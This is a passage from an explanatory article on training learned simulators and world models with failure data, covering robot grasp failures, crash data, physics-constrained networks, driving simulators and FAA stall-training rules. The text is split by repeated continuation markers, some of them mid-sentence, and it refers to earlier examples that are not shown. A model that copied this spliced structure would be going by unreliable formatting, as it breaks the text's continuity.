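The ordinary failures reduced optimism by 12 percentage points, but mostly by lowering every prediction. The altered sequences lowered the values for failures much more than for successes.

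This fits the proof about pairs, because an altered sequence is identical to a successful one until the change. Only about half of the ordinary failures had a success from the same starting position, and even then the actions differed from the first step. But the test consisted of altered sequences, which gave the model trained on similar sequences an advantage. The two sets also differed in when and how the robot failed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the shared beginning caused the difference in results.

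False labels can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, Xu and colleagues trained a model with every altered sequence labeled a failure, including the 580 successes. On failures from the training data, only 10% of its predictions were optimistic, compared with 17% for CureWM. It would have looked better by that measure alone, but it gave successes an average value of only 0.147. On new sequences, it was optimistic about 58% of failures, and its value gap was 0.103, compared with CureWM's 0.282.

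Better discrimination doesn't guarantee better behavior either. Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, and a version trained for simulated kitchen tasks got worse at some of them after learning from failed grasps. It opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and may have learned to copy some of the failed actions. When Xu and colleagues turned off the part of training that imitates failed actions, it closed a pair of doors in all 30 attempts instead of 23, but its value gap halved.

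### Learning the outcome without copying the action

*FACT*, by Peng, Liang and colleagues, builds this separation into a model that chooses actions and predicts their results. When a run fails, the model doesn't learn to imitate the actions, but it does learn to predict the failed outcome and a lower value. The predictions depend on the action the robot actually took, so even a bad action gives a correct example of its results.

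*FACT* (2026) reports that performance improved as the developers added failed runs, and that the model became less likely to predict success after bad actions. The failed runs came from policies, and this kind of data helped little in Xu and colleagues' matched comparison. The two results don't contradict each other, because that comparison used 140 such failures with one training method and did not test FACT.

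CureWM needs a robot or a conventional simulator to carry out every altered sequence. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the learned simulator generate a video of what an altered sequence would do. The alterations change where the gripper ends up, so it may miss the object. No real recording exists to compare the video with, but some errors are obvious, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it.

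People labeled defects like this in a collection of about 45,000 generated videos, and a second model learned to detect them. Li and colleagues then trained the simulator to produce videos with fewer detected defects and rewarded it for matching real recordings where these existed. In a separate test with altered actions, human judges found implausible interactions in 10 of 160 videos (6.25%), down from 77 (48.12%).

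A plausible video can still be wrong. A simulator could avoid such defects by showing the gripper miss every object and leave it on the table. So Li and colleagues also used DreamTrue to estimate the success rates of four robot policies, and compared its estimates with a conventional simulator's results. DreamTrue's estimates were off by 7.08 percentage points on average, compared with 12.92 for a baseline that often showed failed grasps succeeding. DreamTrue's predictions therefore became more accurate as well as more plausible, at least on the three tasks tested.

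The method works best for errors a person can see. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when something blocks the camera's view, the second model may reward a video that looks right but is physically wrong.

In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a simulator to match real outcomes, including both the robot's successes and its failures. The correlation between simulated and real success rates, averaged over four tasks, rose from 0.602 to 0.885. The training requires a real recording of each outcome, so it can't correct predictions about actions nobody has tried.

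### What failure records leave out

Dropped cups and spilled candy are easy to record. Recordings of severe harm come mostly from accidents, and the videos usually lack the actions that a simulator needs. A dashcam records the road but not the pedals or the steering wheel. Developers can estimate the car's path from the images, which is enough to train a simulator to predict many crashes, as the Wisconsin group did. But if the car slides on ice with its wheels locked, it follows almost the same path whichever way the driver steers. Developers then can't tell from the path what the driver did, or from the video what would have happened if the driver had released the brake.

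Each recorded accident also shows the result of only one course of action. To compare braking with swerving, a simulator needs examples of both, but a driver can't return to the moment before a crash and try the other option. Videos of similar scenes can partly make up for this, but the scenes may differ in ways that affect the outcome, such as how slippery the road is.

Accident records are also a selected sample. Suppose one car in 1,000 crashes at a certain junction, and a collection contains every crash but only 1% of the safe passages. About 9% of the recordings show a crash, and a simulator trained on them without correction would predict a crash 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. Developers can correct for this if they know how the collection was made. Correction is harder when people mostly upload dramatic crashes, because the recorded crashes also differ from typical ones in how they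 happen and how severe they are.

Staged failures avoid these problems because the developer knows the actions and decides what to record. But mild failures may not predict severe ones. A car at 50 km/h has 100 times the kinetic energy it has at 5 km/h, so seeing a bumper spring back after a slow collision is little help in predicting how a fast one would damage the frame.

The change from harmless to harmful can also be abrupt. In CureWM's tests, Xu and colleagues weakened the robot's grip by different degrees, on a scale up to 1. At 0.2, one of 56 sequences failed, and at 0.4 none did, but at 0.6, 40 did. A developer who had tried only the two milder settings would have had one failure to learn from and little sign that weakening the grip further would cause many more.

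Cost also limits staging. Crashing a $30,000 car as often as Gandhi and colleagues crashed their drone would cost $345 million. Researchers also can't crush a person's hand to see what a robot's camera would record. A dummy can take the person's place, as it did in the Wisconsin group's braking test, but a dummy on a cart doesn't jump back at the sound of brakes, as a person might. Most of CureWM's failures took place in a conventional simulator, where nothing real can break, but it can show only the kinds of harm its physics includes.

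## Filling gaps with physics and hand-built simulators

A physical equation can predict what happens at a speed nobody has tried. When a car skids to a stop on a level road, friction slows it at a rate of μg. Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared, and μ is the friction coefficient, which describes how well the tires grip. The braking distance from speed v is then

d = v²/(2μg)

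On a dry road μ might be 0.7, so the car slows at almost the same rate as in the notebook example. Suppose an agent records two hard stops, one from 5 meters per second (18 km/h) that takes 1.8 meters and one from 10 meters per second that takes 7.3. A straight line through these two points predicts a stopping distance of 18.2 meters from 20 meters per second, but the equation gives 29.1.

The equation has only one unknown, so a single measured stop is enough to fit it. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so the stop from 20 meters per second is 16 times as long as the stop from 5. Measurement errors grow by the same factor, so a mistake of 10 centimeters in the slow test becomes 1.6 meters in the fast prediction.

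On ice, μ might be 0.1, and the car would need 204 meters to stop from 20 meters per second. The equation still holds on ice, but the dry-road value of μ doesn't.

Developers add physics to a learned simulator in three main ways. They can keep the equations fixed and fit only a few parameters, as in this example, or add a learned correction to the equations. They can also design a neural network so that its predictions always obey a conservation law.

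### What gentle braking leaves unknown

Careful drivers rarely skid. When they brake gently, the car slows at the rate they ask for, and friction only sets the upper limit:

deceleration = min(b, μg)

where b is the deceleration the driver requests with the pedal. Suppose b is 2 meters per second squared at every stop in the log. Then every road with a μ above 0.204 produces the same log. A stop from 10 meters per second takes 25 meters whether μ is 0.25 or 0.7.

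An emergency stop from 20 meters per second would take 29 meters on one of these roads and 82 on the other. As with the two mountains, more data of the same kind wouldn't show which road it is, so the agent can't predict the emergency stop even though it has the right equation. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the parameter.

The agent is still better off than one with no equation. The log rules out any μ below 0.204, because the car would have skidded. An emergency stop on that road therefore takes at most 100 meters, and a pessimistic agent can leave that much room.

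The agent can also measure μ with little risk by braking as hard as it can from 5 meters per second on an empty strip of the same road. The car stops after 1.8 meters if μ is 0.7, 5.1 meters if it is 0.25 and 12.7 meters on ice. The agent can then use the measured μ in the equation to predict how far the car would skid at a dangerous speed. A Lipschitz limit would only give bounds that widen as the speed increases.

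This works only if the same μ applies in both cases. On a wet road, a film of water can lift fast-moving tires off the surface, so a slow test would overestimate the grip at high speed. The test also doesn't measure the grip on an icy patch around the next bend.

### Equations with a learned correction

Real objects seldom follow a simple equation exactly, so developers often let a neural network learn the difference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ExPhy*, took this approach with PhyODE, a model that predicts how several objects slide and collide. PhyODE first estimates each object's mass, friction and bounciness from its recorded motion. It then calculates how the scene changes:

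dZ/dt = f(Z, P) + λ · r(Z, t)

Z contains the positions and velocities of all the objects, and P contains their estimated properties. The function f is the ordinary equation for friction, r is a learned correction, and λ sets the weight of that correction. When two objects touch, a separate equation instantly changes their velocities.

PhyODE's training data came from a conventional simulator, in which objects started at speeds of up to 3 units in each direction. In one test, the objects started at speeds of 3 to 5 units and farther from the center. On the longest forecasts in that test, PhyODE's average position error was 33.1% lower than the best competing model's.

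Wang and colleagues also found that a model can forecast motion accurately without estimating the physical properties accurately. PhyODE's own equations show one way this can happen. If objects i and j approach each other at relative speed v, the collision changes the speed of object i by

(1 + e) · v · mⱼ / (mᵢ + mⱼ)

where e is the bounciness and mᵢ and mⱼ are the masses. Multiplying both masses by five leaves the result unchanged. Friction slows an object at the rate μg, which doesn't depend on its mass either. Blocks of 1 and 2 kilograms therefore move exactly like blocks of 5 and 10 kilograms.

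A robot that watches such blocks could predict all their movements and still not know how heavy they are. It would have to lift a block or push it with a known force to find out. The mass matters if a block lands on someone's foot, because the heavier one hits with five times the energy.

The learned correction's accuracy also depends on its data. Far from any recorded situation, f still describes friction, but r can be as wrong as any other neural network.

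### Networks that conserve energy

A Hamiltonian neural network learns the total energy H of a system as a function of the positions q and momenta p of its parts. Two equations from classical mechanics then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Any motion that follows these equations exactly keeps H constant, so a simulated pendulum can't gain energy from nowhere, even in a state far from the training data.

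The simulated system can still move wrongly if the network has learned the wrong energy function. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* that the error in the predicted motion depends on how steeply the energy error varies, so even a tiny energy error can matter. One of their test systems is a chain of springs whose force includes a small ripple, a · sin(ks), where s is how far a spring stretches. The ripple adds (a/k)(1 − cos ks) to the energy. With a = 0.5 and k = 100, a network that missed the ripple would get the energy wrong by at most 0.01 but the force by as much as 0.5.

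The paper's own network calculates the chain's energy by applying the same small functions to each group of neighboring parts and adding up the results. It predicted six systems more accurately than competing networks, including at energies outside the training range. A chain can have more total energy than any in the training data even though each spring stretches by a familiar amount, so the network only has to add up energies like those it was trained on. That advantage would disappear if a single spring stretched further than any spring in the data.

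Conservation of energy is also of limited help in modeling accidents, because cars lose kinetic energy to heat and bending metal when they brake or collide. A network that strictly conserves the sum of kinetic and potential energy could never show a car braking to a halt, so developers have to add friction separately.

### Predictions outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested how well video generators work as simulators without built-in physics. They trained the generators from scratch on simple animations, such as a ball rolling at constant speed or two balls colliding. Given the first three frames, the generators had to produce the rest.

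For the rolling ball, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 within its training range, barely above the measurement error of 0.010. When the ball's speed or size was outside that range, the error was 0.427. Neither larger models nor more videos reliably reduced this out-of-range error.

A model trained on collisions with some combinations of speeds left out still predicted those combinations well if the training data surrounded them, but it made large errors beyond the outer edge of the data. Many hazards lie beyond that edge because they involve more speed, more force or less grip than anything in a log of safe operation.

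Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. One model, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn around. The same tendency may explain why driving simulators trained on few crashes made the car brake by itself, since most recordings of a close approach end with a stop.

The models were better at combining familiar events. In a test with falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but 10% when it had trained on 60. A simulator might therefore predict an unrecorded accident if its data contain every part of that accident.

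These models were small, and video generators have improved since. But according to the survey *World Models* (2026), current ones still reproduce patterns such as falling and flowing without enforcing the physical laws behind them.

Adding physics to a learned simulator fills its gaps only if the physics constrains predictions beyond the training data, and some common methods don't do that. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) describes a simulator of a two-jointed arm that was given the true damping of each joint (how strongly the joint resists motion) but not the equation that uses it. The damping values made the simulator more accurate within the training range, but its accuracy fell sharply once the first joint's damping left that range. A version that inferred the arm's physics from example observations did better there.

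Penalizing a network for breaking physical laws can fail in a similar way. *Physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling for immersed boundary systems* (2026) compared three simulators of a fluid flowing around a structure. The first learned from data alone, the second was also penalized during training for violating the physical equations, and the third had the equations built in. In flow conditions outside the training range, errors in the first two grew quickly until the predictions became useless, while the third became only moderately less accurate. Built-in equations are used in every prediction, even at points where a penalty would have no effect because training never applied it there.

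Building a physical law into a model may still leave the most important behavior undetermined. *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) trained energy-conserving networks on settings where motion is mostly regular, then tested them on settings where chaos becomes widespread. Conventionally trained networks, including an ensemble, conserved energy but predicted motion that was too regular, like the motion in their training data. Networks with randomly chosen internal features tracked the growth of chaos in all four families of systems tested, although they had the same training range and obeyed the same law.

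The most favorable result comes from *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), in which language models wrote formulas, subject to physical constraints, for how materials such as rubber resist stretching. The researchers fitted the formulas to three ways of loading the material. In the tests, accuracy did not drop noticeably for other loads or beyond the training range. Rubber suits this approach because its resistance changes smoothly until it tears, but a formula for stretching doesn't predict the tear.

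### Dangerous driving in a hand-built simulator

Developers can also keep the learned simulator's design unchanged and produce the missing recordings with a hand-built simulator. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) did this for driving, combining about 4 million clips of real driving with 88,000 clips from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. Roughly half of the CARLA clips, or only about 1% of the whole collection, showed dangerous driving.

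In each dangerous clip, a competent driving program drove for one second. A second program then took over for four seconds and turned at random, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the car ahead. These clips show different actions in similar situations, which recordings of careful human driving lack. The real footage shows what actual streets look like. Yang and colleagues note that simulators trained only on artificial scenes generalize poorly to real ones because the two look so different.

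They also trained a version without the CARLA clips. The first column below shows how far the car in the generated video strayed from the path it was supposed to follow, in 540 ordinary driving scenes from a dataset ReSim had not trained on. For the second column, the simulator generated a video for each of two proposed paths in each of 300 difficult scenes, and the car took the path whose video earned the higher reward.

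| Simulator | Path error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Best possible | 0.58 | 94.2 |

The lowest possible path error isn't zero because the measuring method makes errors even on real video. The CARLA clips removed about half of the error above that minimum. They also raised the driving score by 4.4 points, though averaging the two proposed paths already scored 66.8. Both versions of ReSim used a reward model trained on CARLA, so the comparison understates CARLA's overall contribution.

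Neither column measures whether ReSim predicts crashes correctly. For dangerous actions, 15 people compared videos from the three simulators and mostly preferred ReSim's, but they judged only realism and how well the car followed the given path. In one of the failures Yang and colleagues show, the car passes through a parapet.

### Simulated failures for robots

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built *ProWorld*, a simulator for testing robot policies, and measured the effect of artificial failures against real results. They started with successful grasps in a hand-built simulator, replayed each one with the arm shifted slightly to the side, and let simulated contact and gravity determine what happened. If the object rose by less than a set limit of at most 5 centimeters, they kept the recording as a missed grasp. These failures made up 10% of the data in the last stage of training. Xu and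 colleagues' altered sequences work similarly.

ProWorld then estimated the success rates of three policies on four tasks, and the developers compared the estimates with real robots. Adding the failures raised the correlation from 0.93 to 0.95. With only 12 pairs of policy and task, so small a difference could be chance. The straight lines fitted to the results are more informative:

without failures: estimate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.41

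with failures: estimate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.53

For a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the first line gives an estimate of 26% and the second 19%. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, they give 87% and 84%. The simulated failures therefore helped most with the worst policies, which ProWorld had been overrating, but its estimates for them were still too high.

Without the failures, most of the visible errors occurred where the gripper touched an object. Including them let ProWorld show an empty gripper rising while the banana stayed on the table. Objects that bend or change shape remain difficult for ProWorld.

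### A learned model against a simple rule

The simplest hand-built simulator of traffic assumes that every other car keeps its current speed and direction. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) compared this rule with a learned model. Every half second, a decision program called Jev received a prediction of what would happen in the two seconds after each of up to five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and then chose one.

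The learned model predicts how each driver will accelerate and steer, and a fixed equation for vehicle motion turns these predictions into a path. Half of the model's training episodes included deliberately forced actions, so it had data on mistakes and recoveries.

The comparison used simulated highway merging and replayed recordings of real highway traffic, with 500 runs of each. Qu and colleagues measured false alarms, which are safe actions wrongly predicted to be dangerous, on separate recordings.

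| Source of predictions | Collisions, merging | Collisions, replayed traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | False alarms, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Constant velocity | 2.8% | 1.8% | 6.1% | 17.0% |
| Learned model | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| Copy of the test simulator | 2.0% | 0% | 0.6% | – |

Predicting with either the rule or the learned model prevented most of the collisions. In merging, the car had 14 collisions with the rule and 12 with the learned model. In replayed traffic, it had 9 with the rule and 14 with the learned model. These differences could be chance. The learned model was less overcautious. When a passenger in replayed traffic asked to stop, the car took 1.8 seconds on average with the learned model and 3.4 with the rule. The rule assumes that the car behind won't brake, so it often predicts a rear-end collision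 when the car slows down.

That mistake is pessimistic, which probably helps explain why such a crude rule was so safe. The rule is too optimistic about a car ahead that is about to brake, but the error stays fairly small over two seconds. The rule also uses no training data, so it can't fail because a hazard was missing from that data. The learned model has no measure of its own uncertainty and can't detect when a situation differs from its training data.

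Comparing any learned simulator with a one-line rule is a useful check. If the simulator can't prevent more collisions than the rule, its developers have little reason to trust it in the rare cases that the rule gets wrong.

### Airline stall training

Aviation regulators have faced the same gap for decades. An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots need to practice recovering from stalls, but flight tests deep into a stall can be too dangerous, so simulators have to represent conditions for which there is little or no recorded data.

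The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) requires simulators used for stall training to have a model that extends at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the stall occurs. The FAA examined accidents to choose this minimum. In the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in 2009, the stall began at about 14 degrees and the angle peaked at about 27, after the pilot had repeatedly pulled against a device that pushes the nose down. A model that meets only the minimum wouldn't cover that peak, but the agency reasoned that an instructor should stop the exercise well before the angle gets that high.

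The rule doesn't require flight tests at angles where they wouldn't be reasonably safe. The aircraft maker Embraer explained in its comments that full stalls can require a parachute on the tail, which changes how the aircraft recovers. The FAA therefore accepts models based on engineering analysis, with an expert pilot to judge the result.

Another manufacturer, Dassault, objected that a simulator extrapolating from partial data might behave very differently from the real aircraft. The FAA agreed that data were missing for some kinds of stall. In those cases, it required an expert's judgment instead of a comparison with flight data for simulators already in use. A model's supplier can also declare the model's limits, which restricts the simulator to certain maneuvers.

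The FAA requires simulators to be more accurate before a stall than after it. A simulator must reproduce the signs of an approaching stall for the specific type of aircraft, including how strongly the aircraft shakes. After the stall, the motion is unstable and varies from one stall to the next, so the simulator only has to behave in a way typical of the aircraft. According to the FAA, it doesn't matter whether the simulated aircraft rolls 10 degrees to the left or 20 to the right, provided that the pilot reduces the angle of attack before correcting the roll.

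So the simulator has to be precise about where danger begins but can be approximate about how the stall unfolds, because one recovery procedure works for all the variations. This reasoning may not apply to a learning agent. A pilot learns the procedure from an instructor, whereas an agent trained by trial and error learns whatever works in the simulator. If the simulated aircraft always rolls to the left, the agent may learn to steer right before the roll begins. Its developers could prevent this by varying the roll from run to run, but they would have to know roughly how much real stalls vary.

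The expert's judgment also depends on having experienced the hazard. In an FAA study of stall models, all ten test pilots who had stalled the real Boeing 737 stressed that it was important to reproduce the heavy shaking. They could compare the simulator with their memory of the real stall. For a new kind of robot, there may be nobody with comparable experience.

### Contact, fracture and people

Contact is hard to simulate because small differences decide the outcome. Kang and colleagues found that their models could not determine from an image whether a ball would fit through a gap when their sizes differed by about one pixel. An equation for contact can calculate what happens for each exact size, but it doesn't remove this problem because it still needs the size as input.

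Many simulators leave out the physics of fracture. In PhyODE's equations, a collision changes how objects move but never breaks them. Suppose a robot drops a porcelain cup from a height of 1 centimeter and measures how high it bounces. If the bounciness e is 0.5, the cup rises to e², or a quarter, of its original height. For a drop of 1 meter onto stone, the same equation predicts that the cup will bounce 25 centimeters without breaking.

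Repeating the gentle drops would measure e more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the force at which the cup breaks. A developer could add a breaking strength to the equations, but safe data would give only a lower bound on it, as gentle braking does for μ. A fall of 1 centimeter that leaves the cup intact shows only that the cup can withstand that impact. Finding the breaking strength would require breaking a cup or using a table of strengths from someone who had broken some.

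Human behavior has no equation comparable to the one for braking. In Qu and colleagues' replayed traffic, the other cars followed their recordings until the automated car pulled in front of them, and then followed a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. The test therefore measures how well the predictions work among drivers who react as the formula prescribes. A real driver might be looking at a phone, or might speed up to close the gap. A developer can write such behavior into the simulator, but first has to think of it and decide how often it happens.

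Developers can prepare for some of what safe recordings don't reveal. If μ could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.7, they can test a policy in a hand-built simulator with values across that range, including both ends. If the policy never crashes in these tests, they don't need to know the exact value. If it crashes in some, they know to measure μ before they let the policy drive.
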